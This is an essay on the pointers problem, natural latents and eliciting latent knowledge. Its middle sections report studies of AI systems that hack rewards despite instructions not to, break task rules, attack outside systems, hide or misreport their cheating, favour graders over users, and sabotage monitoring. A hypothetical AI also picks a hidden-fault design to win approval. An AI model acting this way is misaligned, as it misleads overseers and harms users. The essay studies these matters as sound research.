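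Several readers doubted that the example was a problem. One pointed out that a short paper about a decisive experiment can rightly change how neuroscientists divide up the brain. Similarly, in a standard model of a magnet, when neighbouring atoms influence each other weakly, distant parts are independent and the natural latent is empty. Once the influence is strong enough, most of the atoms line up, and their common direction becomes the natural latent.

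Another suggestion was that a realistic Bob would represent the two hypotheses separately, with a latent variable for each. He would then have a variable for the message under the hypothesis that the cable works, even though he thinks that hypothesis is unlikely. This seems right for people, who can discuss theories they don't believe. It would also allow translation one hypothesis at a time, much as in Kosoy's proposal, where every hypothesis has its own interpretation map. But the theorem doesn't guarantee that an AI's model would separate its hypotheses in a form that a person could match.

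### Two particles and a locked box

Alice and Bob must also divide the world into the same parts. *Natural Abstractions* (2023), a long critique of Wentworth's earlier work on the subject, shows how much this can matter.

Erik and colleagues consider two particles on a line, either both near +1 or both near −1, each with some small random jitter. If the parts are the two positions, either one reveals which side of zero the particles are on, and the side is a natural latent. But the same system can be described by the particles' centre of mass and the distance between them. The centre of mass reveals the side, while the distance depends only on the jitter. If the jitter follows a bell curve, these two new parts are independent, so the natural latent is empty. Physicists use both descriptions, and Erik and colleagues know of no good theory for choosing between them.

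The gas is less sensitive to the choice, because almost any two regions that are large enough and far enough apart will give the same temperature. *Natural Latents: The Concepts* treats this as the usual case. People also tend to divide a scene into regions of space and periods of time, and a machine with cameras could easily do the same. It is reasonable to hope that it would do this for trees and gases, but it is harder to say what the regions would be for a person's reputation.

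Erik and colleagues also object that information theory doesn't account for how hard something is to compute. The product of two primes determines both, but nobody knows a practical way to recover them if they are large enough. In the same way, an AI's latent could determine the health of the birch without anyone being able to work it out. The theorem guarantees that t exists, but not that a computer could run it or that an engineer could find it. This is the most serious gap for a tool meant to convey human wishes to a machine, because the tool has to compute t.

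The 2025 theorem does answer one of their complaints, which was that some of the older results applied only in the limit of infinite distance. Most useful concepts matter at ordinary distances. The speed of a rotating gear, for example, matters to someone standing beside it but not to someone in another galaxy. The new theorem applies to any two parts, however close, if the conditions hold.

### Condensation

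Sam Eisenstat's *Condensation: a theory of concepts* (2025) approaches the same subject differently. *Research directions in condensation* describes it as a mathematical theory of how to organise descriptions of the world into conceptual parts. Suppose someone has to store information before knowing which questions will come up. Compressing everything into one file takes the least space, but they must then unpack the whole file to answer any question. *Condensation and relevance* contrasts this with sorting the information into separate droplets, so that a typical question requires only a few.

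Three photographs illustrate how condensations differ from natural latents. The first shows a birch, the second shows the same birch beside a lake, and the third shows only the lake. Suppose the states of the birch and the lake are independent. No natural latent covers all three photographs, because the first and third have nothing in common, while the second shares something with each. A condensation has one latent for the birch, attached to the first two photographs, and another for the lake, attached to the last two. One needs only the birch latent to answer a question about the first photograph.

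Eisenstat scores a set of latents by how much information one must look up to answer the possible questions. A perfect score requires, among other things, that each latent be recoverable from any one of the observables it contributes to, which is redundancy again. Two sets of latents that both score perfectly correspond to each other, provided each latent is compared together with those above it in the structure.

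Condensation therefore seems better suited to a whole world model, in which most concepts apply to only some observations. But it starts from a given list of observables, so the two-particle example is a problem for it too.

### Bluey, Fido and monogamy

Even a perfect method for translating natural latents would help only if the things people value are natural latents. In June 2026, *A Test Suite for Concepts* objected that Wentworth and Lorell keep using gases, dogs, teacups, coins, magnets and trees as examples, and very rarely discuss friendship, loyalty, beauty or goodness. Its author wants to construct latents carefully for a fixed list of examples, much as programmers run the same tests after every change to a program. The list includes balls in general, a particular ball called Bluey, oranges, a volume of gas, dogs in general, a particular dog called Fido, monogamy, and consciousness.

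We can probably describe Fido with a natural latent. Let X₁ be Fido this week and X₂ be Fido next month. His posture and last meal will have changed, but his genome, scars and most of his habits will not. Wentworth and Lorell give a general version of this example, in which part of a system's state almost certainly persists while the rest gets thoroughly mixed. The persistent part should then be an approximate natural latent between the earlier and later states.

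Monogamy is a harder case because it isn't obvious what the parts are. They could be two years in one couple's life, which share a promise and a set of habits, or two large groups of couples from the same country, which share laws and customs. These are different latents, and someone who values monogamy may care about either.

Readers suggested further examples. One doubted that "chair" is natural, since stools, rocking chairs and airline seats have little in common except that one person can sit on them. Another proposed honesty and asked whether a person who sets an ant trap is being dishonest. The ants carry home poison they mistake for food, yet most people wouldn't call this lying, perhaps because they don't think of ants as partners in communication. The reader worried that if honesty exists only between minds on a similar level, a superintelligent AI might not apply it to people.

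A third reader thinks words like "honesty" and "pest" have approval or disapproval built into them. This threatens the approach more than the chairs do. Two agents could make all the same predictions about who says what to whom, and agree on why, yet disagree about which acts deserve to be called honest. The theorem helps somewhat, because people's use of the word is also observable. A machine that accurately predicts what different groups of people call honest needs some variable to explain why they agree. That variable would capture how people use the word, including their mistakes, and not necessarily what they would endorse on reflection.

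The theorem seems more likely to apply to happiness than to honesty, and certainly more likely than to ghosts. A single smile reduces the man's uncertainty about his neighbour only from 0.88 bits to 0.62, but he might learn how she generally feels from either of two separate weeks in her company. The theorem would then apply to her general mood, though not to whether she is happy at a given moment.

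### Do different minds learn the same concepts?

Wentworth's *natural abstraction hypothesis* goes further than the theorem. Erik and colleagues divided it into two claims, first that many kinds of mind learn similar high-level summaries of the world, and second that these summaries are functions of redundant information. They found no theorem that establishes the first claim, and they noted that there had been no major experiments nearly two years after Wentworth announced a project to test the hypothesis.

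The way children learn words is evidence that the hypothesis holds among people. A one-megabyte picture has 8 million bits, so there are 2⁸⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible pictures. A child who considered every possible way of sorting them into dogs and non-dogs would need about that many labelled examples. Children usually need between one and five. *Natural Latents: The Concepts* concludes that they must already have noticed a small number of candidate kinds before anyone tells them the word. The argument is strong, but children also share a brain structure and a way of life with the adults who teach them, and an AI may share neither.

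Erik and colleagues found mixed evidence from neural networks in 2023. Image-recognition networks often develop similar internal circuits and learn to classify examples in a similar order. AlphaZero, which taught itself chess, developed some concepts that human players use. But BERT language models from separate training runs generalised differently to new tasks. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda trained small networks to combine elements of mathematical groups, and found that networks with the same design and data order still learned different representations.

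In 2024, Huh, Cheung and colleagues proposed the *Platonic representation hypothesis*, that neural networks trained on different data and for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. Using captioned pictures, they measured how often the pictures an image model places close together have captions that a language model also places close together. The overlap was larger for more capable language models, as the hypothesis predicts. But the highest score was only about 0.16 out of 1, and they left open whether the rest was noise or a real difference.

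In a later test, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used models that turn texts into lists of numbers. They trained a translator between two such models without showing it the same text in both forms, and its translations came close to what the second model would have produced. This is encouraging because computers can run the conversion. But both models had learned from human writing, so the result is weak evidence about a machine that learns mainly from other sources. The translator also matches whole texts, not individual concepts such as health or fairness.

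Wentworth and Lorell read the evidence more optimistically. They consider convergence the default outcome, at least to a large extent, and point out that engineers can merge separately trained networks and find many human concepts inside them. Such findings make it likely that a capable AI will have something close to the concept of a tree, although it could have the concept without aiming at it. The findings are weaker evidence about the boundaries of the concept, where a powerful optimiser may end up.

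### When a concept is missing

A machine could also have every concept people use and others too. Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept frustration*, study what happens when people's list of concepts leaves out one that matters. They imagine someone who believes the Earth is flat and navigates by distance from the North and South Poles. He expects one distance to rise as the other falls. But a traveller who goes down into the ocean gets closer to both poles, which makes no sense to the flat-Earth believer until he learns about depth.

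Parisini and colleagues call such a hidden concept *frustrating*. Two known concepts and one hidden concept form three pairs, and each pair tends to move either together (+) or in opposite directions (−). The hidden concept is frustrating if the product of the three signs is negative. They tested this with the poles and two sets of real data.

| Known concepts | Hidden concept | Known pair | Hidden and first | Hidden and second |
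|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distances to the North and South Poles | Depth | − | − | − |
| Positive and negative sentiment in headlines | Strength of sentiment | − | + | + |
| White upper parts and gull-like shape in birds | Solid wing pattern | + | + | − |

For each task, they trained a *concept bottleneck model*, which predicts using only concepts that people supply, and a *sparse autoencoder*, which breaks down a network's internal activity into features without a preset list of what to find. They measured how strongly those features contradicted the expected relation between the known concepts. One version of the measure gives more weight to directions that affect the answer in borderline cases, and another weights all directions equally.

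In 50 simulations each of a round Earth and a flat one, the weighted measure was higher for the round Earth (p = 0.0054), while the unweighted measure showed no clear difference (p = 0.118). Another experiment used 600 artificial datasets with a controllable hidden concept. When the hidden concept was frustrating, the bottleneck model predicted less accurately and represented even the known concepts less faithfully. An unrestricted network did about equally well whether the hidden concept was frustrating or reinforced the known ones, so the task itself was no harder.

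The real data consisted of 28,000 news headlines, which the models had to classify as sarcastic or not, and photographs of gulls and terns. In both tasks, adding the missing concept reduced the frustration between the other two (p = 0.0488). This is weak evidence, since it comes from ten overlapping splits of each dataset and the p-value is only just below the usual threshold of 0.05. The mathematical analysis also assumes that the concepts follow bell curves and combine linearly.

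The experiments do show how translation can go wrong when each known concept has a counterpart in the machine. If a person's concepts leave out something that links them, the counterparts can behave in ways the person believes impossible, and a model restricted to the person's concepts learns distorted versions of them. But Parisini and colleagues knew which concept was missing because they had removed it. Someone who found a frustrating feature in a more capable AI would still have to work out what it stood for.

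## An AI asked to design a fusion generator

If an AI learns its concepts from human writing, people may not need to search its model for the right concept. They could say what they want, and the AI would know what they meant. The AI researcher Richard Ngo raised this idea with Wentworth in the discussion under *The Pointers Problem*. He thought a highly capable AI would probably understand his English very well, and would even know what a more intelligent Ngo with clearer concepts would want his words to refer to. He asked why that wouldn't solve the problem.

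### The button and the leak

Wentworth answered that the AI also has to *do* what he means, so the program or feedback that shapes it has to point to what he means. Suppose developers train an AI to maximise how often he pushes a button, and he tells it he will push it if the AI designs him a fusion power generator. Even if the AI knows exactly what he wants, it will still readily give him a design with side effects that he is unlikely to notice until after he has pushed the button.

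Say it has two designs to offer. One has thick containment, which makes it expensive, and there is a 10 per cent chance that he sends it back. The other is cheap and slowly leaks tritium, the radioactive hydrogen in its fuel, into the groundwater. The leak would take ten years to show, and he would push the button for this design 97 times out of 100. The AI's expected utility for a design d is

E[u | do(d)] = P(push | do(d))

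which comes to 0.90 for the sealed design and 0.97 for the leaking one. What the AI knows about his wishes enters only through the probability on the right, where it helps the AI predict which faults he will look for. An AI that understood him less well might have offered a design with a fault he would spot.

### What Ngo and Wentworth each call the problem

Ngo agreed with all of this but thought it was a different problem. Wentworth's post asked which variables in another model correspond to a person's latent variables, and Ngo held that an English sentence could pick those out. He considered building a feedback signal that refers to them a separate task, which he called the *motivation problem*. He imagined talking to an alien about human happiness until they agreed on what the term referred to, then finding that the alien didn't care about it. This seemed to him quite different from the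 problem with a child who believes in ghosts.

Wentworth replied that "find" was ambiguous. The AI may well have variables that match what he means, but he still has to know which ones they are, or point to them some other way, before he can build the feedback signal. He sees the question of whether a matching concept exists as only one part of the pointers problem.

Ngo objected that a pointer would then be a different thing for every kind of mind. One alien might obey any command it understood, so a precise English phrase would be enough. Others might need rewards for labelled examples, surgery on the right cluster of neurons, or thousands of years of selective breeding. Wentworth thought these cases shared the problem of specifying the goal correctly. The command has to cover everything the alien wouldn't guess, the examples have to reward the right thing in every respect that matters,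 and the surgeon has to find the right neurons. He treated getting a system to follow a good specification as a separate problem from the pointers problem.

The exchange runs together three questions, and most of the disagreement is about which name covers which.

| Question | Ngo's name for it | Wentworth's name for it |
|---|---|---|
| Does the AI have a concept that matches the person's? | Pointers problem | Part of the pointers problem |
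| Can people pick that concept out well enough to train on it? | Motivation problem | The rest of the pointers problem |
| Does the trained AI act on it? | Motivation problem | A separate part of alignment |

The questions are distinct, but their answers affect one another. With the obedient alien, people can pick out a concept just by naming it, because the alien can use its own understanding to work out what they mean. Another reader asked whether the feedback has to be right in every respect, since the human reward system presumably isn't, and people still end up with values. Wentworth answered that designers would still have to know which values they were aiming for, whatever method they used to instil them.

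### Does the same word carry the same concept?

Adam Shimi, another alignment researcher, doubted Ngo's premise. He suggested that an AI's deep model of fusion generators might include only the most efficient ways of fusing nuclei, while his own, more concrete idea of a generator included safety guidelines. He and the AI would then be using the same words with slightly different meanings, as physicists of different periods have done with "gravity" and "electricity."

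A further comment distinguished two senses of "understanding what I mean." An AI might be very good at predicting what a person will do after saying or hearing certain words, or it might translate each of the person's concepts into one of its own that covers nearly the same things in the world. The AI with the button needs only the predictive kind of understanding. Nobody in the exchange showed that an AI that gets better at prediction will eventually be able to translate concepts in this way.

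In *Towards a Less Bullshit Model of Semantics*, Wentworth and Lorell later tried to say when two agents mean the same thing by the same words. When Alice and Bob both hear "and then the fox jumped", each updates a variable in their own world model. They mean the same thing if those variables correspond. As a small test, Lorell had a standard program sort about 150 irises into clusters by four measurements, then ran it again from a different starting point. The cluster label from either run carried 1.57 bits of information. Knowing a flower's label in one run left only 0.22 bits of uncertainty about its label in the other, so each label contained about 86 per cent of the information in the other.

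If words name clusters like these, two minds could agree on a word's meaning after hearing it once or twice. But both runs used the same program and the same four measurements, so they don't test Shimi's worry, which is about minds that attend to different features. Wentworth and Lorell accept that the minds would also have to agree on which features to use, and that clusters are far too simple for everyday language.

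### Pass the butter

After GPT-4 came out in 2023, a reader returned to Wentworth's post and declared the matter more or less settled. The reader argued that a robot run by a language model, if asked to pass the butter, would take this to mean the butter on the table, and would not try to turn the universe into computers to be more certain it had passed it.

Matthew Barnett made a more careful argument that year in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*. Some people had said that GPT-4's common sense should make MIRI researchers more optimistic. By Barnett's account, the researchers replied that they had always expected a powerful AI to understand human values and had doubted only that it would care about them. Barnett agreed that they had never doubted it would understand, but he argued that they had also worried about the intermediate task of specifying a function that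 judges outcomes about as well as an ordinary person does.

An AI that merely understands people doesn't supply such a function, because it may lie or say nothing. Barnett argued that GPT-4 comes close to supplying one, since anyone can ask it whether an outcome is good and get a sensible answer. One of his examples is an old essay by Yudkowsky about a man who wishes for his mother to be far from the centre of a burning building, and gets his wish when she is flung out of it. Any person would make the judgements missing from that wish, and language models now make them too. Barnett didn't claim that GPT-4 cares about human values.

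His distinction between understanding, specifying and caring closely matches the three questions in the table. He was probably right about the first two where the outcomes are familiar and somebody describes them in words. The fusion generator is less familiar. A function that scores descriptions will give the leaking design a low score only if the description mentions the leak or the model can find it in the blueprints. People can also trust its answers only as far as they can check them.

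In the replies, one commenter agreed that many people had changed their minds. He recalled that in 2007 they had thought only a superintelligence could extract human values in a convenient form, and that it would kill everyone before it was useful. Another, apparently Nate Soares of MIRI, struggled to see why GPT-4's skill with ethical questions should matter unless he had once claimed that understanding ethics was a hard part, which neither he nor Barnett believed he had done.

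A third reader thought that the harder a machine optimises for a specification, the more exact the specification needs to be. Suppose a judge recognises every excellent plan but also mistakes one bad plan in ten thousand for an excellent one. Someone who tests the judge on a dozen plans will probably see no mistakes. But if a machine searches a million plans, of which ten are excellent, the judge will approve those ten and about a hundred bad ones, so about 91 per cent of the approved plans will be bad.

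Barnett had anticipated something like this. He thought it unreasonable to demand moral judgement better than a human's, and inconsistent with the standard that essays like Yudkowsky's had set. He may be right about the essays, but that doesn't help someone who has to use the judge in this example. That judge could be better than almost any human, and most of the plans it approves could still be bad.

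### Told not to cheat

Barnett's evidence came from asking models questions. Since then, researchers have collected a good deal of evidence on what models do when an unintended action scores well. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a review for MIRI, describes *reward hacking* as pursuing an undesirable strategy that scores highly but isn't the intended behaviour. The review reproduces a June 2025 experiment by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR gave a model the same task with several different additions to the prompt and counted how often it hacked the reward.

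| Addition to the prompt | Reward hacking |
|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| Use only methods that the task's designer probably intended | 95% |
| Please do not cheat | 80% |
| Please do not reward hack | 70% |
| The work will help research on Alzheimer's disease, so take no shortcuts | 70% |

The differences between the rows may mean little. Every figure is a multiple of five, which would fit 20 runs per prompt. In that case, 80 and 95 per cent are 16 and 19 runs, and chance would produce a gap at least that large about a third of the time. But none of the requests came close to stopping the behaviour. *Quickly Assessing Reward Hacking-like Behavior in LLMs* separately compared five models, using scenarios adapted from METR and another group, Palisade. OpenAI's o3 hacked by far the most, often after being told not to, while Claude 3.5 and Claude Opus 4 were among the models that hacked less. Claude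 3.5 was also the judge, so the ranking calls for some caution.

These results show that plain English did not work as a pointer for those models on those tasks. They don't show why, because a model that misunderstood "cheat" would produce the same results as one that understood the word and ignored it.

The models' written reasoning helps tell these apart. Rogero quotes notes that OpenAI models wrote during training. One model proposes to "fudge" a function so a check always passes, and another plans to skip the work and return success, ending "Let's hack." He also reports METR's finding that models sometimes break an instruction not to cheat while referring to it in their reasoning. These models had a concept of cheating close enough to the human one to use the right word for what they were about to do.

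### Is it cheating if the model thinks it is allowed?

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) studied this on a larger scale in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*. In its tests, a model has to find a hidden string of characters by breaking into a simulated computer system. The tasks therefore require some hacking, but each has rules about what the model may attack. AISI counts it as cheating if the model breaks these rules to reach its goal by a shortcut. Another language model read the full record of each attempt and flagged cheating, and the researchers checked that model against examples they had found by hand. Since it may miss some cheating, AISI treats the results as lower bounds.

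Every model in the analysis sometimes tried to cheat without being prompted. They searched the internet for solutions, attacked machines that were not the target, and probed the testing software for the answer. A set-up mistake made one task impossible, and the model working on it wrote a program, ran it on an outside service on the open internet, and used it to try to get into AISI's systems. More capable models did not cheat consistently more or less than weaker ones, which AISI takes as a sign that the details of training matter a lot.

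When AISI asked the models afterwards, they did not reliably admit what they had done, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. They often said the action was allowed. AISI acknowledges that some of this may be genuine misunderstanding. If so, the problem is partly the one Shimi described, in which the model has a concept of cheating but its boundary differs from AISI's. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview each sometimes called their behaviour acceptable and sometimes unacceptable, so the boundary may not be stable even within one model.

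Misunderstanding can't explain everything, though. AISI also found cases where a model's reasoning included the question of whether an action would be cheating, and the model then took the action. In other cases, the same kind of reasoning led the model not to act. So the concept of cheating has some influence on what these models do, but other influences can outweigh it.

This seems to happen most when the work is hard. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises a study of the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. On hard tasks, agents routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish, or to appear to have finished. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken extreme actions to gain long-term power. According to the newsletter *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, METR documented 44 incidents of deception or overreach,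 and 16 per cent of the successful runs on its hardest tasks involved cheating. In July 2026, after the period METR covered, OpenAI models attacked the website Hugging Face and several other victims. Rogero writes that they apparently did so to cheat on their tests.

METR also ran into a pointers problem. It rates models by their *time horizon*, the time a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In June 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more than any public model METR had tested, and The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports that it tried to hide the cheating. According to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*, the model's horizon was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and over 270 hours if it counted as success. METR cares whether the model can do the task, which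 is a latent variable, and a passing score was no longer a reliable measure of it.

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that METR was somewhat reassured because the cheating was fairly overt and OpenAI had detected and reported it. But Apollo Research, another testing group, found that GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned being tested far less often than GPT-5.5 had. It may recognize tests less often, or it may recognize them but mention them less.

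### Serving the grader

When an AI understands a request but does something else, it is usually because training reinforced a shortcut that scored well. Demski's bridge-builder had the same weakness, because "whatever these people labelled a bridge" fitted its examples at least as well as "bridge" did.

OpenAI and Apollo Research tested which of two such goals a model had picked up. By Rogero's account, they fine-tuned o3 on assumptions about what users and developers prefer and about what the grading algorithm prefers, to see what it did when the two conflicted. It strongly favoured the grader, increasingly so as its training went on. This is only one model, and no longer a recent one, but it is better evidence than the cheating rates because the model had information about both sets of preferences and the experiment made them conflict. The training had selected the grader's preferences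 even though the model could represent the user's.

That is relevant to the second row of the table as well as the third. Nobody at OpenAI wanted a model that serves graders, but the company's feedback didn't distinguish that goal from the intended one, just as the button didn't distinguish a sealed generator from a leaking one.

### Describing a character

Developers can also aim a model by describing in ordinary English how it should behave, as Anthropic and OpenAI do in long published documents that they use in training. A language model was trained on millions of pages about honest and dishonest people, so a rule such as "be honest" may be enough to select a concept it already has. The same rule would be useless to AIXI, whose hypotheses are arbitrary programs.

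Anthropic has published an account of why this might work, the *persona selection model*. A language model first learns to predict text, and so learns to simulate many characters, real and fictional. On this account, the model is like an actor or an author, and the assistant that people talk to is one of its characters. Developers then have to get the model to play the right character rather than build a set of values from nothing, and a written description is one way to specify that character. Anthropic says it has found this mental model useful, and points to human-like patterns in how its systems generalise from training.

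Some of the best evidence for the idea comes from research on cheating. Anthropic found that when a model learned to hack its rewards, it also became much more likely to deceive people, disrupt monitoring and sabotage safety research, though nobody had trained it to do so. That makes sense if the model had learned to play the sort of character who cheats, but would be odd if it had learned only a few tricks for passing tests. Anthropic then tried *inoculation prompting*, telling the model during training that reward hacking is fine. According to Rogero, this worked better than ordinary training on human feedback, which had removed the bad behaviour from casual chats but not from more complex tasks.

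So a sentence of English changed what the model learned from its training. A model that has permission to take a shortcut is following instructions when it takes one, so it has no reason to conclude that it is a cheat. This suggests that a description can settle which of several lessons a model draws from ambiguous feedback, which is encouraging for anyone who hopes to use words as pointers. Center on Long-Term Risk's *A Case for Model Persona Research* makes a similar argument, and describes personas as an especially tractable way to steer how AIs behave in unfamiliar situations, including when overseers are too weak to detect reward hacking. Rogero cautions that researchers don't fully understand why inoculation works and have found gaps in it.

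Day-to-day use also gives the optimists some evidence. The research group Transluce examined real coding sessions and found high rates of two kinds of misconduct, overstating success and weakening review, but judged only about 2 per cent of the sessions severe. An AI that did not understand what its users wanted would do far worse. The acceptable rate depends on what the AI is building, though, and 2 per cent is clearly too high for fusion generators.

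### A kind superintelligence has no examples

In March 2026, *I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* accepted the persona selection model as roughly true but argued that it would still fail for artificial superintelligence (ASI), an AI far more capable than any human. The training data contains no superintelligent AIs, so a model becoming superintelligent has to extrapolate how a superintelligent version of its character would behave. People who reflected on their values would also be extrapolating, but by a different process that might lead to different results.

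A kind nurse might persuade a frightened patient to accept an injection. Her powers of persuasion are limited, so the examples of kindness in human writing give little evidence about how a kind agent would act if it could talk anybody into anything. A kind superintelligence might use that power whenever the patient would be better off, or it might hold back so that people make up their own minds. Both extrapolations fit every nurse who has ever lived, much as the two rewards in de Blanc's short corridor were equal in every cell. The character's description relies on a concept that is clear enough among humans but unclear in the situations where the machine will use it.

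In the discussion, one reader suggested extrapolating a good character's values and reasoning instead of their actions, and thought personas might at least give an AI a tendency to correct its own mistakes. The post's author doubted that even values and reasoning would extrapolate well so far from the training data. Another reader pointed out that people choosing how to enhance themselves would also have no benevolent superintelligence to imitate, and would have to work out what to become as they went along.

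That is true, so the lack of examples can't be a decisive objection on its own. But people who enhanced themselves in small steps could stop after each one and ask whether they still cared about the right things. A model's character would change through further training on tasks that a program can score, and models already cheat on tasks of that kind.

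## A weather reporter asked about the sunshine

Training can reward only what an evaluator, whether a person or a program, can check. Much of what people value is hard to check, so it matters whether feedback can aim an AI at a variable its developers never observe. Answering questions is the simplest case, since the AI only has to report the variable, not change it. Suppose an AI has worked out something its developers don't know. They want an honest answer when they ask about it, but they can't reward the right answer without knowing which answer is right.

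*Eliciting latent knowledge* (ELK; Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) posed this as the problem of training an AI to report what it believes instead of what a human judge would accept. The Alignment Research Center, which published the report, describes the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a person's. ELK is therefore closely related to the pointers problem, but it also requires training to find the map.

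### A diamond behind a camera

Their example is a vault that guards a diamond with sensors and machinery. An AI predicts what the vault's camera would show after each possible sequence of actions, people judge the predicted videos, and the system carries out the sequence whose video looks best. Some sequences are too complicated for people to follow, and one of them might let a thief swap the diamond for a fake while the video still looks fine.

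To predict that video correctly, the AI must represent the swap somehow. Christiano and colleagues want to add a second output, a *reporter*, which uses the AI's internal computations to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room. The obvious way to train it is to ask only questions that people can answer confidently, and hope that it then answers harder ones honestly. But two quite different reporters would do equally well in this training.

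The *direct translator* converts the AI's picture of the world into human terms. The AI might represent what is at every point in space, while a person thinks of the diamond as being in the vault, in a robber's bag or out of the country. The translator finds the diamond's coordinates and checks which of these places they fall in. This is the conversion t from one model to another. The *human simulator* uses only the actions and the predicted video, and works out what a person would conclude from them.

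These reporters give the same answer to every question that people answer correctly, so the training algorithm gives them the same score. If people make a mistake, the simulator scores higher because it copies the mistake.

Better training data has limited benefit. One person could secretly attack the vault and then label the result while another watches. Suppose a person might think of a hundred software flaws. The attacker exploits number 9, while the observer checks for numbers 12, 17 and 90 and notices nothing wrong. A reporter that simulates this observer would be penalized in training, but one that simulates an observer who checks all hundred flaws would not. That second reporter would still miss an attack based on physics that no human knows.

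Christiano and colleagues then imagine AI assistants that teach people more science. People could then check more, but the vault's AI may still know things they can't check. Finally, the researchers imagine people adopting whatever model of the world predicts best. That model might not contain diamonds or robbers, and people who used it could no longer label anything except the video itself.

### Arrows into a decision

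*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, June 2026) treats the problem formally. Its main example is an AI weather reporter that receives a report of the temperature, rainfall and wind speed, along with a question to answer. The developers train it on questions about these measurements. Then somebody asks whether the sun was shining, which no instrument recorded.

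They represent this with a *causal influence diagram*, which adds decisions and utilities to the causal graphs described earlier. Circles stand for ordinary variables, squares for an agent's decisions, and diamonds for utilities, here the training score. An arrow into a decision shows what the agent knows when it decides. Y is the sunshine, M₁, M₂ and M₃ are the measurements, Q is the question, D is the answer and U is the score.

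| Arrow | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Y → M₁, M₂, M₃ | Sunshine affects the measurements |
| M₁, M₂, M₃, Q → D | The AI reads the report and the question |
| M₁, M₂, M₃, Q, D → U | The developers check the answer against the report |

The AI doesn't see the sunshine, and neither do the developers, so no arrow runs from Y to D or from Y to U. A variable is *observable* at a decision if an arrow leads from it to that decision, and *latent* otherwise. The same variable can therefore be latent for one agent and observable for another. Neptune was latent for the astronomers who inferred its existence from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, but it became observable for Johann Galle when he pointed a telescope at it in September 1846. In ELK, "latent" means latent for the people asking the question, whether or not the AI can observe the variable.

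The developers could buy a sunshine recorder, which would add the missing arrow from Y to U. Friedl and colleagues accept that this sort of fix sometimes works, but doubt that people will ever be able to observe every fact they want to ask about.

In this framework, an agent adopts a policy for each set of circumstances instead of following one fixed rule for answering. It is *robustly capable* if its policy is the best available under every change in circumstances. Suppose the wind gauge jams and always shows "no wind", while the developers score answers about wind against another station's readings. Once a robustly capable agent learns of the fault, it stops repeating the gauge's reading and infers the wind from the other measurements and from how windy it usually is.

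A *training strategy* has three parts: a score computed only from variables the developers observe, a procedure for collecting data under the conditions available to them, and an algorithm that trains an initial agent on the data. A strategy solves ELK if it produces a robustly capable agent that answers questions honestly, including questions about variables that are latent for the developers.

### Honest mistakes

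An answer is *truthful* if it is true. It is *honest* if it states what the agent considers most likely. Let o be everything the agent observes and let Pᴬ stand for probabilities in the agent's own model. Then the answer y is honest if, for every other possible value y′,

Pᴬ(Y = y | o) ≥ Pᴬ(Y = y′ | o)

Friedl and colleagues illustrate the difference with two football referees. One trusts his linesmen, who are right 99 per cent of the time, and repeats a call that happens to be wrong. The other has linesmen who are always right, but he believes someone has bribed them, so he overrules a correct call. Both referees are honest but make the wrong call, the first because he lacks information and the second because he has a bad model of the world.

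If neither fault is present, honesty and truthfulness coincide. Friedl and colleagues prove that a capable enough agent's best guess is always correct when its observations determine the value of Y. Their proof uses an earlier theorem by Richens and Everitt, which shows that in almost all environments of a certain kind, an agent must have learned an accurate causal model if it adapts well enough to changed circumstances. But the condition on observations is strong. Temperature, rain and wind don't determine whether the sun was shining, so even a perfect weather reporter will sometimes give an honest answer that is false.

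An agent that earns points for true answers expects to score highest by stating its best guess. Statisticians extend this to probabilities with a *proper scoring rule*, which gives a forecaster the best expected score if she states the probabilities she believes. But the rule needs the outcome as an input, so it can't score a forecast of sunshine if nobody measured the sunshine. It also has to reward every honest forecast, whereas the aim in ELK is an agent that stays honest after the rewards stop.

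### Full marks for both

Suppose the sun shines on 40 per cent of days. The thermometer reads "warm" on 90 per cent of sunny days and 20 per cent of dull ones. After a warm reading, the chance that the day was sunny is

(0.4 × 0.9) / (0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.2) = 0.36 / 0.48 = 0.75

and after a cold reading it is 0.04 / 0.52, or about 0.08. An evaluator who sees the same readings reasons in the same way, and marks "sunny" as correct on warm days and "dull" on cold days. An agent that reports its best guess gets full marks. So does an agent that predicts the evaluator's verdict, which Friedl and colleagues call an *evaluation simulator*.

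After training, someone installs a heating vent beside the thermometer, which then reads "warm" every day. The agent learns about the vent but the evaluator doesn't. The reading is no longer evidence of sunshine, so the chance of sunshine is back to 40 per cent and the honest answer is "dull". The evaluation simulator still answers "sunny". The table compares this case with the vault and with Friedl and colleagues' example of an AI that checks computer code.

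| Case | Honest agent | Evaluation simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Warm reading during training | Sunny | Sunny |
| Cold reading during training | Dull | Dull |
| Warm reading beside the vent | Dull | Sunny |
| Code with a flaw too subtle for the engineer who evaluates it | Incorrect | Correct |
| Vault with a convincing fake on the pedestal | Diamond gone | Diamond safe |

The impossibility theorem makes three assumptions. First, the training score rewards answers that match the evaluator's best guess. Second, the evaluator makes no mistakes under any of the training conditions but does under some other condition. Third, the training strategy is *indifferent* between agents that are robustly capable under the training conditions, so for all the developers know, it may produce any of them. The theorem states that such a strategy may produce the evaluation simulator instead of an honest agent.

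In the proof, an evaluator makes a "mistake" when the agent's best guess about the verdict differs from the agent's best guess about the truth. By this definition, the evaluator of the sunshine makes no mistakes during training, although the verdict is false on 16 per cent of days.

The proof compares two goals. Let E be the evaluator's verdict.

U = 1 if D is the most probable value of Y given what the agent observes, and 0 otherwise

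Ũ = 1 if D = E, and 0 otherwise

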